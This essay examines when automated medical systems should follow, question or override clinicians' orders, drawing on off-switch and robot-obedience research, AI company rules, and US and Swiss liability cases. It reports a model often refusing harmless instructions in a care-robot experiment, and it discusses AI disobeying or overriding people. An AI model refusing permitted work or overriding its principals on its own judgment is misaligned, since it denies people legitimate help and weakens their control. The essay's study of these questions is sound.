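Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. The example suggests that a machine need not defer to someone less competent, but this holds only if the machine's confidence is justified. A pump that is wrongly 95% sure will have almost no reason to ask a question just when asking would help most. Kolt discusses training "humble" agents that remain uncertain about their principals' goals and are more likely to seek clarification.

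*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when a robot has the wrong model of what a person cares about. The robot uses the person's orders to infer what they want, then does whatever best serves those wants. If its model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often. Adding irrelevant factors to the model makes the robot more obedient than it should be.

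The AI model made a similar mistake when it treated a woman's second ramipril tablet as a duplicate. An order can look irrational because the system doesn't have the reason for it.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a way to detect the problem. They show that a robot using one common method of estimating what a person wants should nearly always follow the first order it receives. If it is inclined to disobey that early, its model is probably missing something, and it should become more obedient. A hospital could apply a rougher version of this test. If a newly installed checker flags a large share of an experienced doctor's orders, the hospital should look for faults in the checker before questioning the doctor's judgment.

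### When disobedience is justified

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with an accurate model of what a person wants does better by sometimes disobeying a person who makes mistakes, because a robot that follows every order can never do better than the person giving them. But they recommend erring on the side of obedience for now, because the models aren't accurate.

Their robot can't ask questions, so disobedience is its only protection against a bad order. A pump that can contact the neurologist gets most of the benefit of disobeying by asking instead, without having to rely on its own model as much.

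The usual example of good disobedience is a guide dog that refuses to step into the road because a car is coming. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI systems should be able to do something similar, and describes five steps that lead to it. In the nicardipine case, they would be:

1. **Keep a standing goal.** The pump must not endanger the patient.
2. **Interpret the immediate instruction.** The neurologist wants the drip to start.
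3. **Infer the plan behind it.** The drip should bring the pressure down from 168 to between 100 and 120.
4. **Check whether the plan fits the goals.** The pressure is already 96, so the drip could lower it to a dangerous level.
5. **Mediate.** The pump can suggest another plan, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the order.

A guide dog can usually wait safely on the pavement until a car passes, but a pump that withholds a drug may harm the patient. The dog can also see the car directly, while the pump relies on a blood pressure cuff that may be faulty. The analogy therefore supports withholding an obviously dangerous dose better than it supports choosing a new one.

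Mirsky also wants systems to look beyond the next step. A guide robot might be able to take the turn its handler requests safely, but detect that the route leads to a crossing the handler can't manage. It should propose another route before they get there. Approving a short supply of metformin and asking for a kidney test before the next supply would follow the same principle.

Mirsky thinks that how a system disobeys should also match the autonomy it already has. A grammar checker can offer a correction, while a more autonomous machine might refuse a command or briefly take control. On this principle, a pump that staff have approved only for fixed rates shouldn't start choosing rates because an order looks wrong. Taking control is especially risky during surgery because stopping or changing course can injure the patient.

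Information matters as much as competence. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, extend the off-switch game to cases where the person and the machine have each observed something the other hasn't. In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

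| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission but can't describe the code, the person's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average gain of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without permission and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So always deferring isn't the best policy, even when the person is perfectly rational.

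If the assistant can tell the person which kind of code it has, the person will run the code only when it matches the system. The average is then (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2, which is better than under either of the other policies. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. They assume that asking has no downside and that the person is rational, and no ward fully meets those assumptions.

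It is still a strong reason to send the new reading along with the question. If the system asks only "Confirm nicardipine?", the neurologist has to decide from the old figure of 168. The effect of sharing only part of the information is less predictable. In some versions of the game, allowing a limited message means that the machine defers less under the best policy.

### What AI companies tell their models to do

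Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules for how their general-purpose AI models should behave. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to express disagreement by raising concerns, proposing alternatives, asking for further authorisation or declining to take part. It prefers these to drastic action that a model takes on its own. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to point out when a request seems to conflict with the user's wider goals, and then to respect the user's decision.

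Both sets of rules favour asking over acting alone, which fits the comparison above when a professional can be reached. But the rules are general, so a hospital still has to decide what a pump should do if nobody answers. Written rules also do not guarantee good behaviour. In the care-robot experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 often refused harmless instructions.

### A protocol for clarifying an instruction

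Hospital software could deal with a possible mismatch in these steps:

1. **Check the evidence.** The pump should trigger a second cuff reading before it contacts anyone. This takes about a minute and may reveal a faulty measurement. If the patient could come to harm within that minute, the question should go out at once.

2. **State the mismatch, the evidence and the deadline in one message.** For example: "Your order is to start nicardipine for a systolic pressure of 100–120. The chart showed 168 when you signed it. The cuff read 96 at 14:30 and 97 at 14:32. The patient had a blood-pressure drug in the ambulance. The drip is off. Please choose start, change or cancel by 14:40. After that, this question goes to the on-call neurologist." The deadline should depend on how soon a delay could harm the patient.

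3. **Use a fallback that doctors have approved in advance.** If the deadline passes, the question goes to the on-call doctor and an alarm brings the nurse to the bedside. The hospital should also specify what happens to the drug in the meantime. For a different drug, the safer fallback might be a low dose instead of none. Because doctors have chosen it beforehand, the pump can give that dose as a standing instruction and doesn't have to invent an alternative.

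4. **Repeat the answer back as the treatment the patient will receive.** Staff who take an order by telephone commonly read it back to the caller. Software should repeat the calculated amount as well as the words. "160 mg per kg" looked normal to the resident and the pharmacist in Garcia's case, but "38½ tablets in one dose" would have been much harder to miss. The reply also has to be specific, because "OK" could mean that the pump should start the drip or that it should leave it off.

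5. **Get a second opinion if a confirmed order still looks dangerous.** If the possible harm is minor, the system should follow the confirmed order and record the concern. If it is serious, another doctor should review the order, and the two doctors should talk directly. Neustadt recommends treating such a conversation like a discussion about consent, in which the doctor who objects first acknowledges the benefits of the plan. The software should supply both doctors with the same readings and shouldn't keep sending its original objection.

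6. **Record what happened.** The record should include the original order, each reading and its time, the question, the reply, the name of the person who decided, and what the pump did. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for AI systems that includes checking constraints, being open about uncertainty and keeping detailed logs. Yao would use the log to find the point at which a system departed from its authorised task. That works only if the log also includes questions nobody answered and alarms somebody dismissed.

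7. **Tell the patient what changed.** A nurse could explain to the man, or to his family if he can't follow, that the neurologist ordered a drug to lower his blood pressure but it had already fallen, so the drip is off for now. At home, the patient may still have the old instruction on a label or in a letter. The pharmacy should say which instruction to ignore and give the new dose as a number of tablets, so that the patient can question a packet that doesn't match.

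## What the law asks of nurses, pharmacists and interpreters who pass on instructions

In the United States, a doctor's order does not fully protect a trained person who follows it. How far that person must question the order depends on the job, the state and the kind of mistake. Most rulings on this question come from state courts and bind only courts in the same state.

### Nurses

*Norton v. Argonaut Insurance Company* (Louisiana Court of Appeal, 1962) concerns Robyn Norton, a three-month-old girl with a heart defect. In January 1960 she was in hospital in Baton Rouge, where her mother gave her a daily oral dose of liquid Lanoxin, a digitalis drug that strengthens the heartbeat but is poisonous in excess. The cardiologist, John Stotler, told the mother to give a slightly larger dose that day. He then wrote on the order sheet, "Give 3.0 cc lanoxin today for 1 dose only". He didn't write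 that the mother would give the dose or that he meant the oral liquid.

Lanoxin also came as an injection, which was five times as strong:

- By mouth: 3 cc × 0.05 mg per cc = 0.15 mg
- By injection: 3 cc × 0.25 mg per cc = 0.75 mg

The maker's recommended daily dose for a baby of Robyn's weight was about 0.11 mg.

Florence Evans, the hospital's assistant director of nursing, was helping out on the busy children's ward. She had done mainly administrative work for several years and knew Lanoxin only as an injection. Three cc seemed a lot for a baby, so she looked through the chart and asked two doctors who happened to be on the ward. One thought she was asking about the liquid, and told her that if Stotler had ordered 3 cc, he meant 3 cc. The other thought she was asking about 1 cc by injection, and later testified that he had advised her to consult the doctor who wrote the order. She didn't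 call Stotler. She injected the 3 cc at 1:30 pm, and Robyn died 75 minutes later.

Unlike most of the nurses in Hofling's experiment, Evans had noticed the problem and asked about it. The court still found her negligent because she had given a drug she didn't know well and had not followed the usual local practice of calling the prescriber. Since she chose to ask other doctors instead, the court said, she had to make herself understood "beyond the possibility of error". That standard is very demanding, but the facts show why the wording of a question matters. The first doctor testified that he knew a 3 cc injection would kill a baby that small. He would probably have stopped her if she had said she planned to inject the drug.

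The court found Stotler negligent too, because a doctor who knows someone else will carry out an order must make it clear and unmistakable. His insurer argued that the nurse's mistake was so extreme that it, not his order, was the legal cause of the death. The judges disagreed, because anyone could foresee confusion over a drug that came in two forms, both measured in cc. They reduced the award to $5,000 for each parent plus $807 in expenses and held the defendants liable together for all of it, so neither professional's mistake removed the other's liability.

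In the Illinois Supreme Court case *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the nurses' failing was not pushing hard enough. Dorrence Darling, aged 18, broke his leg playing college football in November 1960, and the doctor on emergency call put it in a plaster cast. Darling was soon in great pain. His toes swelled and darkened, and eventually became cold and lost feeling. Over the next three days the doctor notched the cast, cut part of it and finally split it, by which time the room stank. Darling stayed another 11 days before he was transferred to a larger hospital, where surgeons could not save the leg.

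The court decided that a jury could reasonably find that the nurses had not checked the circulation often enough, and that skilled nurses would have recognised the danger. The nurses would then have had a legal duty to tell the attending doctor and, if he did nothing, the hospital authorities. The jury had set the damages at $150,000, and the hospital had to pay the $110,000 that remained after the doctor's settlement.

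*Darling* is weaker authority for disobeying an order, because no nurse in the case carried out a harmful one. The court also said the verdict could rest separately on the hospital's failure to require a consultation with a specialist. The hospital argued in its brief that a hospital is not liable when a nurse follows a doctor's order, but even it made an exception for orders so obviously negligent that any reasonable person would expect substantial injury. An order for twice the maximum dose on the label, like the one in Hofling's experiment, might well fall within that exception.

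The hospital also argued that it only had to match the care at other local hospitals. The court treated common practice as useful but not conclusive evidence, since a whole profession can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. On that reasoning, a hospital could not defend an obviously dangerous injection just by showing that 21 out of 22 nurses would have given it.

### Pharmacists and the duty to warn

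The learned intermediary doctrine lets a drug maker warn the prescriber instead of the patient. The reasoning is that the maker knows its drug but not the individual patient, while the doctor should know both. AI developers may try to use the doctrine too.

Many US courts have extended the doctrine to pharmacists. They reason that a pharmacist usually doesn't know the patient's full history, and that a pharmacist who had to judge whether each drug was suitable would be practising medicine without a licence. According to Karwaki's *Establishing a Patient-Pharmacist Relationship* (2021), pharmacists in most states only have to fill the prescription accurately. Courts have found no duty to warn about birth defects, addiction, dangerous combinations of opioids and other drugs, or excessive use of methadone.

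Karwaki argues that this view is outdated. Pharmacists now train as experts in medicines, and they are often the last professionals a patient sees before taking a drug. A pharmacist's warning can support the doctor's care instead of interfering with it. Karwaki wants state legislatures to recognise a legal relationship between patient and pharmacist, since courts have mostly declined to do so.

The argument for the learned intermediary doctrine is strongest when the possible mistake is a high dose. Illinois courts have repeatedly refused to make pharmacists warn about excessive doses or overlong treatment. According to National Law Review's *Learned Intermediary Doctrine Protects Pharmacy from Liability for Failure to Warn*, the courts reasoned that the pharmacists had simply filled the prescriptions as the doctors ordered. The right dose also varies by patient, and someone who has taken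 opioids for years may need an amount that would kill someone who has never taken them.

That reasoning doesn't cover every dose. Courts that protect pharmacists commonly still expect them to look out for clear errors, such as Pablo Garcia's 38½ tablets of Septra, a dose no patient needs. The difficult cases involve doses that are unusual but possible. Some courts also protect pharmacists less than those in Illinois do. In *Lovecchio v Rosenthal*, the pharmacist had to pay a quarter of the verdict over a dose three times the typical one.

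The best-known exception is *Happel v. Wal-Mart*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2002. Heidi Happel was allergic to aspirin, ibuprofen and acetaminophen. In August 1993 her doctor prescribed the painkiller Toradol, which people with an aspirin allergy should not take. The doctor knew about her allergies but not that they made Toradol dangerous. The pharmacy had both facts. Happel had described her allergies on each of about six earlier visits, and a worker asked her husband about them again when he collected the drug.

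The pharmacy's manager said a pharmacist would have had to enter a special code to override the computer's warning. Happel had trouble breathing within 40 minutes of her first dose. She called the pharmacy, where someone told her there should be no problem with a reaction. She went to an emergency room in anaphylactic shock, a severe allergic reaction.

The court considered how foreseeable and likely the injury was, how hard it would have been to prevent, and the consequences of imposing a duty. Prevention required one telephone call to the doctor or a word to the patient, and no medical judgment, because the drug's known restrictions already ruled it out for her. The court therefore held that a pharmacy must warn either the doctor or the patient when it knows that the patient has an allergy and that the drug is unsuitable for someone with that allergy. It sent the case back to the trial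 court to decide whether the pharmacy had breached that duty and caused the patient's injuries.

Other states might have decided *Happel* differently. Karwaki describes a 1991 Kansas case in which a pharmacist knew that a drug carried a warning about birth defects, and knew or suspected that the customer was pregnant. The court found that the pharmacist had no duty to warn her. It is hard to see why the doctor's relationship with the patient should matter more in Kansas than in *Happel*, since calling the doctor would have protected it in both cases.

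The Texas case *Morgan v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2000) falls between the two. The court overturned a jury's verdict against the pharmacy and held that pharmacists have no general duty to warn of side effects. But it did not rule out liability in special circumstances, such as when the pharmacist knows that the drug is unsuitable for that patient.

A duty that depends on what a pharmacy knows could discourage it from collecting information about its customers. Wal-Mart argued in *Happel* that pharmacies would stop asking about allergies. The court replied that customers who answer such questions expect the pharmacy to act on the answers, so a pharmacy that asks and then does nothing puts them at risk. That is a good reason to require a pharmacy to act on the answers it gets, but it doesn't give pharmacies a reason to ask.

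Pharmacists face a similar problem. Under the Illinois case *Kasin v. Osco Drug, Inc.*, a pharmacist who volunteers information about some side effects can lose the doctrine's protection, so a cautious pharmacist might say nothing. Regulations can reduce this incentive by making checks compulsory. New Jersey, for instance, requires pharmacists to check the patient's record for interactions and signs of misuse before they supply a drug.

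### The duty to refuse

A warning may do little for someone who is addicted to the drug, which was the problem in *Shamy v. Gamao*, decided by the New Jersey Appellate Division in 2023. *Overdose Death Leads to Suit Against Pharmacies* (Fink, 2025) describes the case for pharmacists. Deanna Shamy died in November 2017 from a combination of the opioid oxycodone and alprazolam, an anxiety drug sold as Xanax. Police found hundreds of bottles of drugs that a single doctor had prescribed for her, along with about 200 fentanyl patches.

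Her father sued four pharmacies, claiming that they should have noticed that the prescribed amounts and frequency were far outside reasonable practice and refused to supply the drugs. The trial court dismissed his claims under the learned intermediary doctrine, but the appeal court reinstated them. The doctrine concerns who must warn the patient, and he alleged that the pharmacies were negligent in filling the prescriptions at all, not in failing to warn her that the drugs were dangerous.

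The appeal court did not find any pharmacy at fault, and it left the trial court to decide what the pharmacies should have done. Its opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind other courts. New Jersey's regulations give pharmacists a right to refuse a prescription to protect a patient's health, but the father needs to establish that they had a duty to refuse. Brushwood, in *Court considers pharmacist liability in opioid-related case*, suggests that pharmacists may now have to know about a patient's underlying condition and refuse drugs that would make it worse, which the ruling allows but does not require.

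The court also made causation easier to prove. Walgreens had last supplied oxycodone to Shamy more than four and a half years before her death, and had never supplied the alprazolam. Under the ordinary test, her father would have to show that she would probably have lived if Walgreens had refused to supply the oxycodone. Because she was already addicted, the court instead required him to show that the pharmacy's negligence increased the danger from her addiction, and that this increase was a substantial factor in her death.

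In return, the pharmacy pays only for the harm its negligence added. For example, if she had a 60% chance of dying from the addiction anyway, the damages would fall by 60%.

### Corresponding responsibility for controlled drugs

Pharmacists also have a federal duty when they fill prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs, which the law restricts because people may misuse them. Such a prescription is valid only if a practitioner issues it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of professional practice. The regulation makes the prescriber responsible for proper prescribing, but "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription" (21 CFR 1306.04, eCFR, *Purpose of issue of prescription*, 1971). Anyone who knowingly fills an invalid prescription can face penalties.

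The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which enforces the rule, long read "knowingly" to include what a pharmacist had reason to know. It expected pharmacists to investigate warning signs, such as an opioid prescribed with a sedative, several forms of the same drug, or a customer who paid cash for controlled drugs but used insurance for others. In January 2025 it revoked the registration that allowed Neumann's Pharmacy in Louisiana to supply controlled drugs, partly because the pharmacy had not resolved such warning signs.

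In February 2026 the federal appeals court for the region, the Fifth Circuit, set that decision aside, finding that the agency had applied a different rule from the one in its regulations (Fifth Circuit, 2026). Hull and Palmer (2026), in *Surprise! Fifth Circuit Rejects DEA’s Longstanding Interpretation of a Pharmacist’s “Corresponding Responsibility”*, explain that the DEA must now prove that the prescription was invalid when the doctor issued it and that the pharmacist actually knew this. Overlooking a red flag is not enough. Even wilful blindness requires the pharmacist to believe that the prescription is very probably invalid and to take deliberate steps to avoid finding out.

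Suppose a pharmacist fills a cash-paying customer's opioid prescription without noticing that the customer is also taking a sedative. The DEA could argue, under its reading, that the pharmacist had reason to know something was wrong. But if the court's reading applies, the agency would have no case unless the doctor had issued the prescription improperly and the pharmacist knew it.

The ruling binds federal courts in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. Williams and Burns (2026) say in *Case Law* that it is unclear whether courts elsewhere will follow it. The federal appeals court for Ohio, Tennessee and some other states accepted the DEA's broader test in 2008.

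The federal rule also differs from negligence law. The Fifth Circuit worried that if every lapse in the standard of care broke the rule, ordinary negligence could become a federal crime. A careless pharmacist in Texas may therefore have complied with the regulation and still face a patient's claim, although *Morgan* would make a claim about a missing warning hard to win.

### Doctors who advise on someone else's patient

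Susan Warren, 54, went to a clinic in Hibbing, Minnesota, in August 2014 with fever, chills and abdominal pain. Tests showed an unusually high white blood cell count. The nurse practitioner, Sherry Simon, believed Warren had an infection and needed to be admitted to hospital. Simon couldn't admit her, so she called the local hospital, which randomly assigned the call to Richard Dinter, one of three hospitalists on duty.

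They spoke for about ten minutes. Simon said she had asked for Warren to be admitted and Dinter had said it wasn't necessary. Dinter said she had only asked whether Warren should be admitted, and that he had replied, "To what end?" Both agreed that he thought diabetes was the likely cause. Simon then consulted a doctor at her clinic, who agreed that diabetes could explain the blood count. She sent Warren home, and Warren died within three days of sepsis from an untreated staph infection.

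In *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a malpractice claim does not require a professional relationship between doctor and patient. Dinter had never met or spoken to Warren, and many states do not allow a claim without such a relationship. In Minnesota, a doctor owes a duty of care to someone who will foreseeably rely on the doctor's professional decision and be harmed if it is careless. The court acknowledged that this was the minority rule, but cited rulings from Arizona, Iowa, Oregon and South Carolina that also allowed some claims without a professional relationship.

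Two judges dissented, pointing out that Dinter couldn't see Warren's records and had only Simon's description, which left out some of her findings. Simon could also have sent Warren to the emergency room. In their view, Dinter could not have foreseen that one short call would settle whether Warren went to hospital, especially since Simon asked a second doctor afterwards. Simon testified, "I had two physicians that changed my mind."

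The majority replied that someone else's later mistake does not excuse a doctor's breach. That answers the point about Simon's choices better than the point about missing information. If Simon left out an important symptom, Dinter's advice may have been reasonable given what he had heard. That would help him show that he met the standard of care, but it wouldn't remove his duty to meet it. The court sent the case back for trial without deciding whether Dinter had been careless.

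AMA's *More physicians being sued by patients they've never treated* reports that the lower courts feared doctors would refuse such calls if informal advice could get them sued. Miller (2020), in *Torts*, also criticises the decision as too broad. But the Supreme Court said it was not ruling on informal advice between colleagues. Dinter was acting under the hospital's admission procedure, and his answer determined whether the hospital would accept the patient.

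The distinction also matters in remote intensive care. A specialist who orders a ventilator setting over video is making a formal treatment decision, while one who tells a friend at another hospital what she would try is probably giving informal advice. The recommendations in the Brazilian trial would be harder to classify, because the remote doctors gave them as part of an organised service but left the decision to the local team.

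### Interpreters

In 1980, 18-year-old Willie Ramirez arrived unconscious at a hospital in Florida. His family, who spoke Cuban Spanish, described him as "intoxicado", meaning he was ill from something he had eaten or drunk. The staff took this to mean "intoxicated" and treated him for a drug overdose. He was bleeding inside his skull, and by the time doctors discovered it, he had lost the use of his arms and legs.

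The mistake changed what the doctors knew about the patient before they gave any instructions, so everyone could have followed those instructions perfectly and still not helped him.

The case ended in a settlement that could pay Ramirez about $71 million over his lifetime. Because it settled, no court decided how much of the injury came from the mistranslated word and how much came from the doctors' failure to look for other causes, though writers often cite the sum as the price of that one word. The case shows how much harm a mistranslation can do, but it doesn't establish what an interpreter owes a patient, because no professional interpreter took part. Section 1557 would now require a hospital that receives federal money to offer a qualified interpreter.

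The reasoning in the nursing and pharmacy cases implies that an interpreter's duty should match their training. Someone trained in medical Spanish should know that "intoxicado" is ambiguous and ask the family what they mean. They can also ask a doctor to repeat an improbable number of tablets. But an interpreter couldn't reasonably be expected to notice that a correctly translated dose was too high for a patient with weak kidneys.

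### What determines how much an intermediary must do

The courts weighed similar facts in these cases, although they didn't use one common test:

| Intermediary | Information they had | What they could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robyn Norton's nurse | The dose looked large | Call the prescriber before injecting | Negligent |
| Dorrence Darling's nurses | The toes were dark, cold and numb | Tell the doctor, then the hospital | A jury could find them negligent |
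| Heidi Happel's pharmacist | The allergy and the drug's restrictions | Call the doctor or tell the patient | Duty to warn; negligence undecided |
| Deanna Shamy's pharmacies | Records of the drugs they had supplied | Consult the doctor or refuse | Claims revived; duty and negligence undecided |
| Richard Dinter | A description over the telephone | Accept or turn away the patient | Duty of care; negligence undecided |

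**Training** determines what an intermediary is expected to notice, but someone who takes on a task without enough training can't use that as an excuse. Evans didn't know that Lanoxin came as a liquid, and the court counted that against her because a nurse on a children's ward should have known.

A professional's liability can depend more on the information they had than on their training. Suppose two equally qualified pharmacists renew metformin for a man whose kidneys are failing. The pharmacist who could see last month's kidney result is much more exposed to a claim than the one who never received it.

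An employer can influence how much its staff know and how much time they have to apply that knowledge. In a suit over controlled drugs, the US Department of Justice (2024) alleges that the pharmacy chain CVS intentionally withheld information that its pharmacists needed to meet their corresponding responsibility. Insurance Journal's *CVS Accused of Illegal Opioid Dispensing in Whistleblower Suit* (2024) reports that CVS is also alleged to have deliberately kept staffing too low to supply these drugs safely. CVS disputes the allegations. If they are true, it would be unfair to put most of the blame on an individual pharmacist who missed a red flag.

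Much of the difference between *Happel* and the excessive-dose cases comes from how obvious the error was. A pharmacist can recognise a forbidden combination from two facts on a screen, but judging a high dose may also require knowing the diagnosis, the patient's tolerance and what the doctor has already tried.

An intermediary's duty after noticing a problem depends partly on whether they have the power to stop the treatment. Evans could leave the syringe empty until Stotler answered. Darling's nurses had no authority to take over his treatment, so their duty was to find someone who did. The court treated Dinter's opinion as more than advice mainly because he had power over admission.

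### Whether a wider duty would obstruct treatment

Doctors have long complained that pharmacists who question prescriptions can keep patients from getting proper care. In 2013 the American Medical Association adopted a policy calling inappropriate pharmacy inquiries into the medical reasons for a prescription an unwarranted interference with the practice of medicine. Doctors objected that they had to justify ordinary treatment to someone who had not examined the patient, while people in pain waited for their drugs.

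Pharmacists replied that the law gives them the corresponding responsibility, and that they can't judge whether a prescription has a legitimate purpose without asking what it is for. The Neumann's case partly supports their answer, because the DEA revoked the pharmacy's registration for filling prescriptions without resolving red flags. Pharmacists who have seen that happen will understandably ask more questions or refuse more often.

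But some refusals don't involve questions about the treatment. Accurate Clinic's *Letter to pharmacist regarding 50 mile policies* (2026) describes a patient whom a CVS pharmacy near the clinic turned away because she lived more than 50 miles from the pharmacy. The clinic, which treats chronic pain in Louisiana, says that many of its patients have no insurance and can't use mail-order pharmacies. The clinic has an interest in getting its prescriptions filled, but its objection is reasonable. Distance can be a reason to look more closely at a prescription, since some people travel to find a careless prescriber, but others travel because few specialists will treat them. If 5% of long-distance prescriptions were invalid, a pharmacy that refused all of them would turn away 19 legitimate patients for each invalid prescription it stopped.

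The objection is much weaker against a duty to ask. The pharmacist in *Happel* could have met that duty with a short call, and the doctor could then have chosen another painkiller. A duty to refuse carries more risk, because a patient who suddenly loses a long-term opioid can suffer withdrawal and may turn to illegal drugs. Courts could reasonably require a pharmacist to warn of a specific, known danger in nearly every case, and to refuse only when the danger is serious and the prescriber has no adequate explanation. A pharmacist who can't reach the prescriber could sometimes supply enough for a day or two, if the law allows it and that amount would be safe.

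## When clinicians, pharmacies and hospitals are liable for an AI intermediary

A court can find a nurse negligent for giving the wrong dose if a competent nurse would have acted differently. If a pump's software gives the wrong dose, the patient has to show that a person or an organisation was at fault.

### Why a patient can't sue the software

Only a legal person can be sued, meaning a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that can legally own property and make contracts. US law doesn't treat AI systems as legal persons, and in 2024 Utah, where Doctronic renews prescriptions, barred government bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person. Software also has no money to pay damages, and it can't owe a professional duty because it belongs to no profession and holds no licence. Swiss criminal law treats surgical robots similarly, according to De Snaijer in *Trusting Robots*.

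An organisation can't easily avoid liability by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot gave a bereaved passenger wrong information about discounted fares. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The ruling doesn't bind US courts, but they would probably also reject a hospital's attempt to blame its pump.

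### Could a court treat software like an employee?

An employer is vicariously liable only if an employee has committed a wrong. Software owes no duty, so strictly speaking it can't breach one. A court could get around this by asking whether a person who did the same thing in the same job would have been negligent. If so, the hospital would pay as though a nurse had made the mistake.

Suppose the pump starts nicardipine although the cuff has just read 96. In an ordinary negligence claim against the hospital, the man must show that the hospital itself was careless, perhaps by never setting a lower limit. If the court treated the pump like an employee, he would only have to show that a competent nurse would not have started the drip. The difference would matter most if the hospital had chosen a good pump, tested it and maintained it, but the error still happened.

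The argument for this approach is that a patient shouldn't lose a claim because the hospital replaced a nurse with a machine. But the comparison with a nurse fails when software does something no human does, such as adjusting a surgeon's movements many times a second. It may also be unclear who the "employer" is, since the hospital sets the dose limits and the vendor updates the software. The approach is still a proposal in US law. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, describes liability for AI's part in care decisions as not yet fully settled.

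### The instructing professional

A neurologist could be careless by writing an ambiguous order, or relying on an old blood pressure reading when a competent neurologist would have asked for a new one. It could also be careless to send the order through a pump the neurologist knows can't read the blood pressure cuff, or to answer "start" without reading the pump's question.

Swiss law is unusually detailed about what a surgeon must know. Under the criminal code, a doctor who injures a patient through a culpable lack of care can face prosecution. De Snaijer compares the surgeon to a driver, who must know how to handle a car but needn't be a mechanic. One surgeon estimates that it takes at least 15 console operations to become familiar with the da Vinci robot and another 50 to operate it correctly, though no medical organisation's guideline sets those numbers. The surgeon must also be able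 to finish the operation without the robot. It is negligent to take on a task without being able to handle it properly.

The surgeon's responsibility depends on how the robot works. The da Vinci counts as an extension of the surgeon's hands, so the surgeon is responsible for its movements unless it malfunctions. A malfunction could make the manufacturer or the person in charge of maintenance criminally responsible instead. CARLO, a robot that cuts bone with a laser, follows a plan that the surgeon programs in advance. The surgeon must get the plan right, watch the robot and intervene if harm seems likely. If the robot cuts healthy tissue and a careful surgeon couldn't have regained control in time, the surgeon wasn't negligent.

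Negligence claims raise a similar question, because the carelessness must have caused the injury. Suppose a laser goes off course for a fifth of a second before it stops, and an attentive surgeon would need a second to react. A surgeon who was looking away was careless, but the cut would have happened even if they had been watching.

Someone else's later mistake can break the chain of causation, but usually only if the professional couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. In *Norton*, the nurse's error was foreseeable, so it didn't excuse the cardiologist. The same reasoning would apply if the cardiologist had sent that ambiguous order to an AI and the AI had specified an injection. A doctor who clearly orders methotrexate once a week probably hasn't been careless if pharmacy software changes it to once a day, unless the doctor had reason to expect the change.

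The doctor who first prescribed metformin is usually even further removed from the harm when an AI renews the drug two years later. If the prescription was right at the time and the doctor had no continuing duty to monitor the patient, the renewal is the decision to question.

### The local clinician or pharmacist

A nurse or pharmacist who works with an AI can be careless by following it or by rejecting it. De Snaijer explains that a Swiss surgeon must be able to check whether a robot's alert is correct. A surgeon who ignores the alert because they don't understand it, or aren't watching closely enough, is negligent. The surgeon may override an alert that seems wrong, but must document the reason. For example, if the robot CARLO warns that the bone can't be cut in a certain way, the surgeon should record why it was right to continue. De Snaijer adds that once a robot has a reliable record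 and is part of normal practice, ignoring it is likely to be negligent.

Liability also depends on whether the professional could overrule the system. In Brookings' *When medical robots fail*, the law professor Frank Pasquale compares prescribing software that warns the doctor about dangerous combinations of drugs with software that blocks them. If a warning is wrong, he thinks the patient should ideally be able to sue both the doctor and the vendor. If the software blocks a combination the patient needed, he considers the doctor no longer responsible, because the doctor couldn't override the block, and suggests that the hospital that bought the system might be liable.

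That seems right about the block itself, but it may excuse the doctor too easily. A doctor who knows that the software has blocked a necessary drug can often call the pharmacy or ask the hospital for an exception, and failing to try could still be careless.

In its April 2026 *Position statement*, the General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), which regulates pharmacists in Great Britain, holds pharmacists and pharmacy technicians personally accountable for their decisions even when they use AI. They must understand a tool's limitations, review its output for accuracy and bias, and be ready to explain how they used their own judgment. They should also tell patients how AI is being used in their care.

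The statement is about professional standards. Breaking them can lead to an investigation by the regulator but doesn't automatically entitle a patient to damages. A court could still treat the statement as evidence of what a competent pharmacist does.

A careless review may not have caused the harm. Suppose a pharmacist approves an AI's metformin renewal without looking at it, and the patient's kidney test result is in a hospital record that the pharmacist can't open. A careful review would have found only the usual drug, at the usual dose, collected on time, so it would not have prevented the harm.

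### Trusting a colleague and trusting a robot

Under a Swiss doctrine called the principle of trust (*Vertrauensgrundsatz*), people who work together may assume that the others will do their jobs carefully. The principle comes from road traffic law and now applies to medical teams. A surgeon doesn't have to check everything the anaesthetist does. The surgeon has to choose, instruct and monitor nurses and assistants properly, but needn't watch them constantly. The protection ends when there is a concrete sign that something is wrong.

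De Snaijer concludes that the principle probably doesn't cover robots, although no statute or court decision clearly settles the point. The main reason is that a robot can't be criminally responsible. A surgeon may be excused when a careless colleague harms the patient, because the colleague can be held responsible. If the law also excused a surgeon who trusted a robot, there might be nobody to hold responsible for the harm.

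This puts a heavy burden on surgeons. They use robots partly because the machines are faster and more precise than people, and checking every tiny movement would defeat the purpose. De Snaijer therefore proposes letting surgeons trust a robot once a competent authority has certified it as safe. Before certification, they would have to treat it with mistrust. Even with a certified robot, they would have to act on a visible defect.

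The proposal suits a bone-cutting robot better than a system that relays instructions. Certification can show that a pump delivers the programmed dose accurately, but not that the hospital has connected it to the right patient's cuff or that the doctor has seen the latest reading. A hospital could reasonably let staff rely on a certified pump's calculations while still requiring them to check the order.

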